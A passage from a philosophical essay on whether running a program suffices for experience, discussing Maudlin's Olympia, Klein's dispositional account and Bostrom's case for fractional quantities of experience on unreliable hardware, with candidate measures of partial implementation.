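Maudlin gives up sufficiency, concluding that running a program is not enough for a mind. A computationalist could instead give up supervenience and accept that experience depends partly on machinery that does nothing. Maudlin illustrates the drawback of this option with two imaginary brain recordings in which the same neurons fire in exactly the same pattern. Between the recordings, someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. Researchers would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times, but the computationalist has to take seriously the possibility that the person was unconscious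 the second time.

He also says that giving up supervenience would undermine the familiar argument that silicon neurons could replace real ones without loss of experience. This objection seems weaker to me than the recordings suggest, at least against Chalmers, because his replacement chips preserve how each neuron would respond to other inputs, not just how it fires on one occasion.

### Does Olympia run the program?

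Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that it does. He argues that in a genuine computation, the input must actively cause what the machine does. When Klara lowers a float into a full trough, the water pushes the float up, and this causes what Klara does next. Olympia's arm moves along the row under its own power, and the water contributes only by failing to set off a spare copy of Klara. If Barnes is right, Olympia has no toothache with or without its spare machinery, so the three claims don't conflict in this case.

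A defender of Olympia could answer that the water has an effect, because it holds each float in place when the latch opens, but it would be odd to call this an active cause of the arm's movements. Chalmers's unfinished suggestion that each transition needs a uniform mechanism might also exclude Olympia, since the arm makes the transitions on this run and a clockwork machine would make all the others.

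Maudlin's final position is close to Barnes's. He allows that a mind may need a certain computational structure, provided that the system's physical activity directly supports the counterfactuals. Barnes makes this requirement part of the definition of computing, while Maudlin thinks a theory of mind has to add it.

But Barnes's condition does not address a smaller change to an ordinary machine. Suppose Klara runs the toothache program itself, with water pushing on floats at every step, and someone slips a strip of metal between two gears that never turn on this run. The input still actively causes everything Klara does. But Klara would now respond wrongly to some other tape, so anyone who requires correct responses to the full range of inputs must say that it no longer runs the program, and that the toothache again depends on a piece of metal that has no effect on this run.

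One response is that the unused transitions belong to the program but not to any particular run of it. Valerie Hardcastle's reply to Maudlin, *Conscious Computations* (1993), suggests this by distinguishing an algorithm for computing a function from the actual computations. If experience accompanies the actual computations, we can ignore the strip of metal, but it seems we can then also ignore everything else that a run doesn't use.

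### Deleting the unused parts

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. He grants for the sake of argument that the robot's program gives it an experience of bright red. He then deletes, one at a time, the branches that the program doesn't take while the square is in view. In the traffic light example, "at red, stay if the button is down, otherwise go to green" would become "at red, go to green". He continues until the program is a single list of states with no branches.

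Each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some states that neither of them enters. If the experience required the full range of states, it would have to change or vanish somewhere in the series. Bishop thinks it implausible that deleting unused states could do this, so he concludes that the last robot sees the same bright red as the first. A simple counter could go through the same list of states under a suitable labelling, and by Putnam's method so could any open system. Bishop takes this as a reason to reject functional accounts of experience altogether.

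Bishop modelled the argument on Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons, and he reports Chalmers's objection that replacing neurons with equivalent chips leaves a system sensitive to its inputs, while Bishop's deletions turn it into a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that losing sensitivity can't matter in itself. Suppose damage to the robot's camera link leaves its image memory permanently holding a picture of a red square. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so it should have the same experience, much like a person hallucinating red.

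This reply doesn't quite answer the objection. Like the blind and paralysed person Chalmers described, the damaged robot is cut off from the world, but its program is intact. If the image memory had held a green square, the program would have reported green. Bishop's stripped program has lost this kind of sensitivity.

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, gives a version that needs no contrived labelling of physical states. He supposes that a complicated Python program, R, is conscious and runs it on an input X. Because the input is known, a programmer could replace R's variables with the values they take on this run, giving R′. Many branches in R′ can never be taken, and deleting them gives R″. On input X, R″ carries out roughly the same operations as R, apart from the work of choosing between branches. Yet if range matters, R″ is less conscious than R. Tomasik shares Bishop's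 discomfort with this, but he doesn't discard range. He lists reliability and counterfactual robustness as separate considerations in deciding how much weight to give the claim that a physical system runs a certain computation.

R″ has also lost less than it might seem. It still runs on an ordinary processor, and if it adds 2 and 3, it uses a circuit that would have added 4 and 7 correctly. A programmer could go further by computing every intermediate result in advance and leaving a program that only reads them from a list. No circuit would then do the additions, and the program would be a replay device like Olympia's arm. Somewhere between R″ and the list-reading program, the case for saying that nothing important has changed becomes much weaker.

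Chalmers holds that a cognitive system must at least be able to function in more than one way. Even if each of us were fated to follow a single path through life, he argues, a description of that path would leave out how we would have acted if things had gone slightly differently. He therefore doesn't count a recording as a cognitive system. In a footnote, he acknowledges Maudlin's worry about blocked connections but says the argument needs a full, separate treatment.

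His point is more convincing about intelligence than about pain. Intelligence is a capacity, so it naturally depends on what someone would do with other problems, while a toothache happens at a particular time. Maudlin draws this contrast himself, although he sees a difficulty in making even intelligence depend on range. Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently with the metal strips out and stupidly with them in, while making exactly the same movements.

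A better reason to want some range is that without it, the parts of a mind need not affect one another. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists cut all the connections in a brain and attach a cartridge to each neuron that stimulates it exactly when it would have fired. They then scatter the neurons across the universe. Every neuron still fires on schedule, but none fires because of any other. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can easily reject this case, since neuron B would now fire even if neuron A did not.

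The same trick works on a combinatorial-state automaton if we require only the transitions on the actual run. We could take one reliable clock for each component of the burned woman's state, put each clock in its own region, and label its successive readings with the values that the component takes during her burn. The clocks would go through her entire trace, with every transition close to certain, and they would satisfy the requirement of separate parts. But the clocks don't influence one another, and we can see this only by asking what the others would have done if one of them had read differently. A criterion that required perfect reliability but no range beyond the actual run would therefore imply that the clocks have the woman's pain.

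### Klein's dispositions

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, offers an account that ignores idle machinery but still requires the active parts to respond to one another. Bostrom draws on the same idea. The problem, as Klein describes it, is that consciousness depends on activity, while computation seems to depend on structure, including structure that does nothing on a given run. He proposes that the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Intrinsic properties are those a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as its shape.

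On this view, the parts must have the right dispositions and exercise them during the run. A glass has a disposition to break when struck, and exercises it when someone drops it. The traffic light's gate has a disposition to output 1 when both old bits and the button are 0, and exercises it each time the light goes from red to green. If the wire from the button snapped and the gate always received a 0 from it, the light would get only one of its eight transitions wrong, the one from red with the button down. Klein allows a system to run a program on some possible inputs but not others, so this light could still run the traffic-light program in full on a night when nobody presses the button.

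Klein's account deals well with Maudlin's metal strips and rusting chains. They lie outside the active parts and change nothing in them, so they cannot affect what Olympia computes on this run. Olympia and the bare arm must then either both run the toothache program or both fail to run it. If both run it, replay devices have toothaches and the necessity claim was wrong. If neither does, Olympia fails to run the program even though it would respond correctly to every tape.

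It seems better to deny that either the arm or the wall of clocks counts as an implementation. The program's rule is to fill a trough because it is empty, and the arm has no disposition to do that, since it would turn the hose on a full trough too. The wall of clocks fails for the same reason, since no clock is disposed to respond to any other.

But this answer still relies on a little range. Saying that Klara fills a trough because it is empty partly means that Klara would not have filled it if it had been full, and on this run it was not full. Maudlin can therefore repeat his argument inside an active part. Suppose the traffic light's gate has a hairline crack in a tiny branch of the circuit that carries current only when the button is down. Nobody presses the button, so no current reaches the crack. If the crack makes no difference to experience, we can add others until each gate can produce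 only the outputs needed on this run, and the light has become a replay device. If it does make a difference, experience can depend on something that takes no part in the activity.

Gary Bartlett concludes in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) that Klein's attempt to rescue computationalism fails. Bartlett thinks a genuine computing system has to be sensitive to its inputs, because otherwise rocks and pails of water would compute whatever a mind computes. But requiring that sensitivity conflicts with the intuitive idea that experience depends only on physical activity, and he doesn't think Klein's account lets a computationalist keep both.

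The crack supports Bartlett if supervenience has to hold exactly as Maudlin states it. But a computationalist could adopt a weaker principle, that experience depends on what the active parts do and how they are made. A crack in a working gate might then matter, even though a strip of metal in an idle machine would not. This gives up part of supervenience but avoids the strangest consequence of Maudlin's case, that a toothache depends on a huge stock of motionless clockwork.

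### Unreliable gates on a lucky run

Maudlin and Bishop both argue by changing something that the run never uses. But the burned woman's computer uses its gates throughout her pain, and their 1 per cent error rate applies to the transitions they make. Someone can therefore agree with Bishop that unused branches don't matter and still require the used ones to be reliable. On that view, a copy of the woman's program without the unused branches could be in full pain on a perfect computer, while the complete program on the noisy computer might not be, even on a run without errors.

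Whether supervenience also threatens the demand for reliability depends on where the errors come from. Suppose each gate is perfect, but a device beside it has a 1 per cent chance at each tick of firing a particle that flips the gate's output. If no device fires during a run, the devices are as inactive as Olympia's frozen copies of Klara, and by Maudlin's reasoning removing them could not change the woman's pain. That reasoning does not cover a worn gate whose voltages sit so close to the threshold that ordinary electrical noise sometimes pushes them across it. Such a gate's physical activity differs from a perfect gate's even on the ticks when its output is right.

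Bostrom's model of a faulty gate gives a third result. In that model, the woman's gates pick an output at random 2 per cent of the time and half of those picks are correct, so about one in 99 of their correct outputs is a coincidence. A lucky run of a thousand gate operations should include about ten in which the inputs had no effect on the output. By Barnes's standard, the computation has gaps at those points, although every state in the trace is correct. The particle devices would leave no such gaps. Two computers with the same error rate could therefore have lucky runs that differ in what actually caused what, even if we ignore what might have happened instead.

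These distinctions don't matter to someone who requires neither reliability nor range, because they count any run with the right trace as a full mind, however it came about. Gates that simply tossed coins would get through a thousand operations without an error about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, against once in 23,000 for the woman's computer, but a successful run would produce just as much pain. This position also gives up both of Chalmers's objections to Putnam's rock, so its defenders need another way to avoid the conclusion that the rock has a mind, such as Tomasik's suggestion that contrived interpretations of a physical system should get less weight.

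## Bostrom's argument for fractional amounts of experience

Bostrom thinks that a lucky run on unreliable hardware can produce less pain than a run on a perfect computer, although the pain feels the same. He comes to this topic by first asking whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or only one.

### When one mind becomes two

Bostrom answers that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. The opposing view, Unification, holds that there is only one experience, however many brains are in that state. He thinks the disagreement is more than verbal because it affects what we should do. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom considers quite likely, every possible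 brain state already exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain.

He also argues that Unification would undermine our evidence about the world. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 when the true figure is 2.7. Our measurement is still good evidence, since far more observers get the right figure than the wrong one. But under Unification, identical experiences count only once, so the experience of measuring 3.1 is as common as that of measuring 2.7, and our measurement is no evidence of the true temperature.

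A defender of Unification could try to avoid these conclusions by revising ethics or the theory of evidence, but Bostrom expects the revisions to be less natural than Duplication. His simplest argument, which doesn't depend on an infinite universe, is that on Unification your brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that some distant brain had been in before. The only explicit defender of Unification he found was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined swapping two identical brains across an operating table, one small piece at a time. Bostrom replies that the swap may make it unclear which person is where, but there are two experiences throughout.

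If copying a mind creates a second experience, the second experience must begin at some point. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires running a conscious mind. No current crosses a plane that runs lengthwise through one of the wires. He imagines sliding a thin sheet of insulation into this plane, then pulling the two halves of the wire apart. Doing this to every wire, gate and memory cell turns one computer into two.

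Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving apart two circuits that are already insulated shouldn't matter either. The second experience must therefore begin when the insulation goes in. If something had blocked the upper half of a wire before then, the current would have crossed the plane to get around it, but the insulation stops current from crossing in either direction.

The insulation can be added gradually in two ways. The first is to insulate one component after another, so that a growing part of the computer exists in duplicate. Once that part is large enough to support an experience by itself, a fragment of the original experience occurs twice. The pain in the woman's fingers might occur twice and the pain in her palm once, but each fragment occurs a whole number of times.

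In another version of the case, Bostrom puts a leaky sheet through every component at once. He models the leaks as random switches that let signals pass between the two halves with some probability. If that probability is high, the halves normally exchange so many signals that they act as one computer. But by an extraordinary coincidence, every switch might stay off for the whole run. The halves would then work separately, although they could easily have failed to. If running a computation requires reliability, and reliability comes in degrees, it seems duplication must come in degrees too. He asks whether there could be 1.78 experiences in this case.

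Someone might take this as a reason to reject Duplication. Bostrom replies that the same puzzle arises without any copying, in a single computer with unreliable parts.

### Three kinds of lucky run

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an unreliable computer could get every state right. In the first two, each gate has a perfectly reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disables the core. While the core is off, the device sets the output regardless of the inputs. He counts this as a malfunction even when the output is right.

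| Case | The gates | The lucky run | Does the computer run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b(i) | Reliable core plus chance device | Every core works throughout | Yes |
| 2b(ii) | Reliable core plus chance device | Some cores are off, but the random outputs happen to be right | No, it only mimics the program |
| 2b(iii) | No core; the gate itself has a fixed probability of error | Every output is right | To some degree |

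The first two verdicts follow Klein's view that a computing system must exercise the right dispositions during the run, and a gate with a disabled core does not exercise them.

Bostrom's example gate picks its output at random 5 per cent of the time, so it gives the right output 97.5 per cent of the time. Over 100 independent operations, the probability that every output is correct is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. The probability that the gate never picks at random is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. About 93 per cent of fully correct runs therefore contain at least one random pick that happened to be right. On average, a fully correct run contains between two and three.

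The burned woman's gates are better, since they pick at random only 2 per cent of the time. Even so, only about one in 26,000 of her computer's lucky runs of a thousand operations would be free of malfunctions, and a moment of pain would surely take far more than a thousand operations. If her gates have reliable cores, practically every lucky run of her program belongs to case 2b(ii), where Bostrom says there is no implementation at all.

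That verdict seems too harsh. Suppose a run of a trillion operations contains one malfunction, and the random output happens to be right. It is hard to believe that this one event removes the whole pain, and Bostrom rejects such abrupt changes in case 2b(iii). More plausibly, each malfunction leaves a small gap in the computation, and the gaps matter more as they accumulate. Since each gap has a location, a cluster of them might remove a particular part of the experience, much as insulating one component after another duplicates a particular part. We don't need fractional quantities of experience to describe such a loss.

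Case 2b(iii) has no such gaps. Bostrom's third kind of gate is an AND gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs. It has no core that either works or fails, so when it gives the right output, it has exercised the only disposition it has.

From the outside, this gate is indistinguishable from one whose core switches off 2 per cent of the time, because both are wrong in one operation out of a hundred. The amount of pain in the woman's computer would therefore depend on what was inside its gates, and no test of their outputs could reveal that amount.

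It is also unclear whether real gates ever fit the third description. If every wrong output has a physical cause, such as a fluctuation in voltage, then on a lucky run no such cause was strong enough to produce an error, which sounds like case 2b(i). The third case is clearest if some chance is fundamental, so that nothing about the gate beforehand determines whether it will err. Bostrom could also say that what matters is the disposition of the whole gate, including its noise. He doesn't claim that all unreliability fits the model of a core and a chance device.

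### The argument for 0.85 of a mind

Bostrom's argument for fractional experience uses the third kind of gate. Picture a long row of computers, all running the woman's program, with gates that become slightly more random from each computer to the next. By luck, every computer in the row goes through all the right states. The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The computers form a continuum, from gates that always follow their rules to gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs.
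2. The run at the deterministic end produces the whole experience, and the run at the random end produces none.
3. There is no sharp cut-off at which making the gates infinitesimally more random takes the experience from complete to absent.
4. No fragment of the experience disappears before another.
5. So what changes along the row is the quantity of the experience, which falls smoothly while its quality stays the same.

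A computer partway along the row might produce 0.85 minds, a number Bostrom chose only as an illustration. He says the quantity is one at the deterministic end and zero at the random end, and varies smoothly in between, but he gives no formula. We therefore can't tell from his argument whether an error rate of 1 per cent would remove a tiny part of the woman's pain or nearly all of it.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the experience doesn't become uniformly duller along the row, which Bostrom doesn't defend at this point. Uniform dulling would involve no sharp cut-off, and no fragment would disappear first. He could answer, as Chalmers did about the fading red, that the woman would then have to be badly wrong about her own pain. This is a reasonable answer, but someone who thinks people can be that wrong about their experiences will not accept the conclusion.

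Anyone who thinks the right trace is enough for a mind must reject Premise 2, because every computer in the row has the right trace. Others may deny that a lucky run on unreliable gates implements anything, in which case the experience is missing long before the random end of the row. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, assumes that an algorithm reliably turns inputs into outputs, and that different inputs would reliably have led to the appropriate outputs. If we read "reliably" strictly, the woman's computer executes no algorithm, even when a particular run turns out well.

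But Percy also allows some tolerance. Dust and stray electromagnetic fields slightly disturb the hands of a grandfather clock, but we can still read the time because the hands stay close enough to the right numbers. Bostrom similarly points out that real computers do run programs, even though their parts are only physical devices. Computers very near the deterministic end of the row must therefore count as running the woman's program. Anyone who denies that her computer runs it has to explain where in the row the computers stopped running it.

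Premise 4 looks safe because Bostrom makes all the gates equally random. On real hardware, some components fail far more often than others, so some parts of an experience could well disappear before others. This might happen even with identical gates, because some parts may take more operations. Suppose each gate errs once in ten million operations, the ache in one finger takes a million operations, and the woman's awareness of the whole room takes twenty million. The first computation would finish without an error about 90 per cent of the time, and the second only about 14 per cent. If a whole computation has to be likely to finish without an error to produce its part of the experience, she would lose her awareness of the room first, and her experience would shrink as in Searle's version of the neuron replacement story.

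Bostrom could reply that only the reliability of individual gates matters. He could also say that each fragment would still need its own sharp cut-off, which premise 3 excludes. The second reply seems better to the extent that premise 3 is sound, but it has the odd consequence that there could be more of the woman's ache than of her experience of the room, even though she experiences both together.

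### Could there be a sharp boundary?

Bostrom's defence of premise 3 is short. The computers change gradually, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to vanish all at once. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, develop a similar argument in more detail. They consider a system that changes in tiny steps from something without a brain into something conscious, such as an embryo developing into a baby. There are four possibilities:

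- the system was conscious from the start;
- it never becomes conscious;
- it becomes conscious at one exact step;
- there is no exact step, and some stages lie in between.

A radical panpsychist, who thinks that every collection of particles has experiences, can choose the first option, and someone who denies that any conscious subjects exist can choose the second. Everyone else must sometimes choose between an exact step and a blurred transition.

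Sudden changes happen in nature, as when water freezes at a particular temperature or a beam snaps under a growing load. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that, outside quantum physics, close inspection of such changes reveals intermediate states. They also point out that a believer in exact steps has to claim that no possible series of small changes ever passes through an intermediate or indeterminate stage. They know of no published argument for this claim that is compatible with a naturalistic view of the mind.

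They do mention one theory with sharp boundaries built in, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's causal structure forms a unified whole. Its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel has argued that this makes the theory less plausible, because a tiny change in structure can greatly change the number of subjects. Someone with independent reasons to believe the theory could instead conclude that experience does sometimes change abruptly. So the case for premise 3 is only as strong as the case against such theories.

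A subtler defense of an exact boundary comes from philosophers who think that vague words have precise limits nobody can discover. On their view, removing one particular grain turns a heap of sand into something that is no longer a heap. Bostrom says in a footnote that his view is consistent with theirs. There may be an exact error rate at which experience begins, but computers on the conscious side of that boundary could still produce different amounts of experience, just as sticks come in different lengths.

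Bostrom's argument therefore excludes a jump from no experience to the full amount, though it doesn't exclude every boundary. The view that implementation is all or nothing requires such a jump.

### Indeterminate or fractional?

We can reject the jump without accepting fractions. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish intermediate cases from indeterminate ones. In an intermediate case, the number of subjects is definite but falls between two whole numbers, such as exactly 0.3589. In an indeterminate case, it is neither definitely true that there is a subject nor definitely true that there is none, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

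They defend only the weaker claim that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea and the taste of a cake. They list Bostrom's view as similar to theirs, but say it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. Still, they say they have never seen a well-developed naturalistic argument against fractional subjects.

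One of their examples uses global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely for other systems to use. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 produced exactly one subject. We could assign numbers between 0 and 1 to the sizes in between, but the numbers might rise linearly, logarithmically or along an S-shaped curve. If the sizes in between were indeterminate cases, it might be better to use the set {0, 1} than to choose a number. If they varied in several independent ways, we might need a list of numbers. Bostrom's row of computers leaves the same choices open, because we can't infer from a smooth change in the hardware how to represent the change in experience.

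Bostrom considers the possibility that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs a mind. He suggests that even then, we could refine our ordinary concept of a mind, which is too imprecise for such cases, to allow for fractional minds. He adds that this refinement could one day matter ethically.

But a blunt concept can be made precise in several ways. Under one refinement, the woman's computer might contain 0.85 of a pain, and under another, 0.4. Someone deciding how much to spend on relieving the pain would need to know which figure is right, and the ordinary concept doesn't determine that. Bostrom himself insists, in defending Duplication, that an arbitrary verbal convention cannot settle whether copying a brain adds pain, and the same should apply to how much pain an unreliable computer adds.

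One objection to indeterminacy favours fractions. Some philosophers hold that nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality, and some hold that the unity of experience belongs to that level. If both are right, there must always be a definite fact about whether experiences are unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that this objection applies to views on which unity is indeterminate, but not to views on which it is definitely intermediate. Someone who accepts the objection and also rejects sudden jumps therefore has a reason to prefer an exact fraction.

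### Less pain that feels the same

Bostrom argues by analogy with copying that a drop from one pain to 0.3 of a pain is the same kind of change as a drop from two pains to one. This is his answer to the worry that even an exact fraction makes no sense if the burn feels just as it did before.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss why fractions of a subject seem inconceivable. In their example, Marcel is drinking tea, tasting a madeleine and remembering Combray. If we take away the tea and the cake, he has fewer experiences but is still one subject. If we then fade his memory until only the faint glow of a lamp is left, he still has an experience. There seems to be nothing halfway between having an experience and having none.

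They reply that the demand to imagine such a state contradicts itself, because it requires imagining what it is definitely like to be something when there is no definite fact about what it is like. That may be a good defence of their own view, but Bostrom can't use it, because he holds that 0.85 of a burn has a definite feel, exactly the same as that of a whole burn.

Bostrom could more simply reply that imagining 0.85 of a burn from the inside is just imagining a burn, because the quantity isn't part of how it feels. Imagining a pain also doesn't tell us whether someone elsewhere has an identical one. But when two people are in pain, we can say what the extra pain consists in, because another person has it. Nobody corresponds to the missing 0.15 of the woman's burn. He suggests that subjects may also come in fractions, but this extends the puzzle from the pain to the person who has it.

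Ordinary life offers no clear example of a fractional amount of experience. When people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, their experience becomes more fragmentary and diffuse, so its quality changes. Its quantity may also fall, but Bostrom concedes that this isn't obvious.

Some philosophers object that consciousness cannot come in degrees of any kind. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the most prominent objections fail. Lee analyses what it takes for a property that varies in degree to count as degrees of consciousness, and applies the analysis to different theories. Whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct, but most theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. On their account, "conscious" sometimes works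 as an adjective with a minimal standard, like "wet". Any amount of water makes a towel wet, but one towel can be wetter than another.

This helps Bostrom answer the objection that an experience either occurs or doesn't, but it doesn't show that there can be 0.85 of an experience. Bostrom's quantity is like the number of people in a room. Two people have more experience between them than one person has alone, but neither is more conscious because the other is there.

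A theory of consciousness could still make reliability matter in Lee's sense. Global workspace theory, for instance, requires information to be available to other systems, and noisy connections might make it less available even on a run when every message gets through. The woman's pain would then be less conscious, which isn't the same as there being a fraction of a fully conscious pain.

Bostrom also uses fractional quantity against Chalmers's argument about the fading red (the fading-qualia argument), which assumes that the patient ought to notice any fading. He replies that the quantity of the experience could fade while its quality stayed constant, leaving the patient no change to notice. He says this undermines one argument for Chalmers's principle without showing the principle to be false. But Bostrom's computers lose experience because their parts become less reliable, whereas Chalmers's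 chips do everything the neurons did. If the chips are also as reliable as the neurons, nothing in Bostrom's argument suggests that the quantity of the patient's experience would fall.

### Doubts about counting copies

Bostrom says that the unreliable computer raises the possibility of fractional experience even for someone who rejects Duplication. He may be right, but his explanation of what a fraction of an experience is depends on counting two copies of a pain as two pains, and counting copies is harder than it seems.

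Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism gives the wrong count of minds. By functionalism he means the view that any system with the same pattern of parts, states, inputs and outputs as a mind is itself a mind. Suppose there are two identical minds, A and A*, far apart. Pruss defines a third system by pairing each part of A with its twin in A*. A pair is in a given state when both twins are in it, and counts as broken if their states differ. Their states never differ, so the paired system goes through the same pattern as A and A*. Functionalism then implies that there are three minds, or only one if the paired system somehow cancels the two inside it, rather than the correct number, two.

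Pruss adds an observer to answer the natural objection that the paired system is just two separate things under one name. The observer would blow up both minds as soon as they diverged. It never has to act, but together with the two minds it forms a system that really would break if they diverged. We might also refuse to count any mind that contains another, but Pruss answers that a tiny conscious creature could take over the job of one small part of someone's brain without ending that person's mind.

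We might avoid this reply with a narrower rule that excludes a system only when it consists entirely of complete copies of the same mind running side by side. The person with the tiny creature in her brain would still count, because the creature isn't a copy of her. But the rule needs a criterion for when copies are separate, or the two halves of every ordinary copper wire would qualify as separate copies. Under Bostrom's test, the halves are separate if each could have acted independently. The number of minds then depends on what the halves would have done in situations that never arose.

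Pruss assumes that the parts of a mind are deterministic, and leaves open whether the argument works if they are not. In the woman's case, a pair of gates would be right only when both twins were, about 98 per cent of the time. If less reliable gates mean less experience, the unwanted third mind would have slightly less experience than each of the other two.

The Slicing Problem, a thought experiment by Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, raises a different difficulty for counting minds by their separation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* includes it among fourteen challenges to digital consciousness or to computational accounts of consciousness. The thought experiment uses a computer made of water pipes, in which a stream stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream misses the output and goes down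 a drain. The pipes and gates are deep enough that a thin sheet, moved in and out by a button, can divide all of them lengthwise. With the sheet in place, each half runs the whole program, and dye added to one half never reaches the other.

If this computer is running the woman's burn, Duplication implies that pressing the button creates a second pain and pressing it again removes one. Further sheets would create more pains without adding any water. A computationalist already believes that a small computer can run the same mind as a large one. If one set of half-width pipes can support a whole mind, it is not surprising that two sets support two, though this will be hard to accept for someone who thinks the amount of experience should roughly match the amount of matter.

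Treating the two halves as one mind also has problems. Suppose three people are suffering in slightly different ways. On that view, we could reduce the number of sufferers to one by making their states identical, even if this made the least unhappy of them suffer more. Bostrom objected to Unification for a similar reason: he thought that a pain should not matter less just because an identical one exists elsewhere.

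Fractional quantities would make the button's effect less abrupt. A sheet full of holes would work like Bostrom's leaky insulation, and the quantity of pain could rise from one to two as the holes closed. But fractional quantities do not explain how the sheet can add any pain at all. If the water flowed perfectly smoothly, none of it would have crossed the middle anyway, so the sheet would add a pain without changing the flow, much as the metal strips in Maudlin's machine took a toothache away. Bostrom can answer that the sheet gives each half its own dispositions. Someone who accepts Maudlin's supervenience claim must instead say that the sheet does not change the number of pains, and so cannot count minds by their separation.

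## Ways to measure partial implementation

Many curves would fit Bostrom's claim that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as gates become more random. Several natural measures of partial implementation give different values even for a single gate that errs one time in a hundred.

### Scoring one gate

The simplest measure is the probability of a correct output, which is 0.99 for the burned woman's gates. But a gate whose output was a coin toss, regardless of its inputs, would score 0.5, and on Bostrom's view it should score zero. We can fix this by subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result. If e is the error rate, the rescaled measure is 1 − 2e, which is 0.98 for the burned woman's gates.

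Information theory offers another scale. Think of the correct output as a one-bit message, and of the gate as a noisy telephone line that flips the message with probability e. The capacity of the line is the amount of information it can carry reliably, per bit sent, if the people at each end use the best possible error-correcting code:

capacity = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of 0.01, the capacity is about 0.92. The gate picks its output at random 2 per cent of the time. If it lit a lamp whenever it did so, the receiver could ignore those outputs and the capacity would be 0.98. The capacity is lower without the lamp because the receiver cannot tell which outputs to ignore.

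We could also score a whole run by the probability that every operation in it goes right. For a thousand operations, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

| Error rate | Correct step | Rescaled so that a coin scores zero | Channel capacity | 1,000 correct steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | about 10⁻¹²⁵ |
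| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

These measures are all standard mathematics, applied to the woman's gates for illustration. Bostrom did not propose any of them for minds. At an error rate of 25 per cent, the rescaled measure would leave half an experience, while capacity would leave less than a fifth. Even for excellent hardware that makes one error in a million operations, the rescaled measure falls by two millionths and capacity by about 21 millionths.

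Capacity also doesn't distinguish a gate that is wrong 99 times in a hundred from one that is right 99 times in a hundred, because a receiver who knows about the fault can reverse every output. The faulty gate passes on plenty of information, but it nearly always does the opposite of what the woman's program requires. The rescaled measure gives it −0.98, which seems a better description of how well it follows the program.

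### Longer runs

The single-step measures have the same value for a moment of pain as for a year of it, but the run-level measure falls by 1 per cent with each operation, so it is 0.37 after a hundred operations.

The run-level measure is therefore a poor guide to how much pain there is. Suppose the amount of pain were the length of the run multiplied by the probability that it contains no errors. A burn lasting a hundred operations would contain about 37 operations' worth of pain, and one lasting a thousand would contain about 0.04. Making the burn ten times as long would remove nearly all the pain, including the pain the woman had already felt.

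We could avoid this by dividing the run into stretches of fixed length and scoring each one separately, but the score would then depend on the length we chose. In a tenth of a second, for example, the emulated mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues describe would carry out about 10¹³ arithmetic operations. Each stretch of that length would score 0.99 on a machine that made one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and about 0.00005 on a machine that made one in 10¹². Both machines are far more reliable than the woman's, yet one would have nearly all of the mouse's experience and the other almost none. For a program this large, a run-level measure gives much the same results as the view that implementation is all or nothing.

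The run-level number is useful before the computer starts, when someone wants to know how likely the right trace is. After a lucky run, the right trace has already happened, and the remaining dispute is about how dependably each state led to the next. A step-level measure fits that question better.

### Gates with the same probabilities

None of these measures can reproduce what Bostrom says about lucky runs. If a gate's core works 98 per cent of the time and the gate otherwise tosses a coin, the probability of a correct output is

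0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

whatever the inputs, just as it is for a gate with no core and a built-in error rate of 1 per cent. Any measure that depends only on transition probabilities must therefore give both gates the same score, although Bostrom judges their lucky runs differently.

A measure that reflected his distinctions would need a record of when each core was working. We could then score each lucky run by the share of its operations in which the core produced the output. A run in which no core ever switched off would score 1, and lucky runs would average 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. But this score can't be applied to a gate without a core, so we would have to go back to that gate's transition probabilities. It is unclear why 0.98 on one scale should mean the same amount of pain as 0.98 on the other.

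Anyone who describes the woman's computer as a probabilistic automaton has a reason to reject Bostrom's distinctions instead. If only the automaton's transition probabilities matter to her mind, what happens inside the gates is irrelevant unless it changes those probabilities.

### Distances between machines

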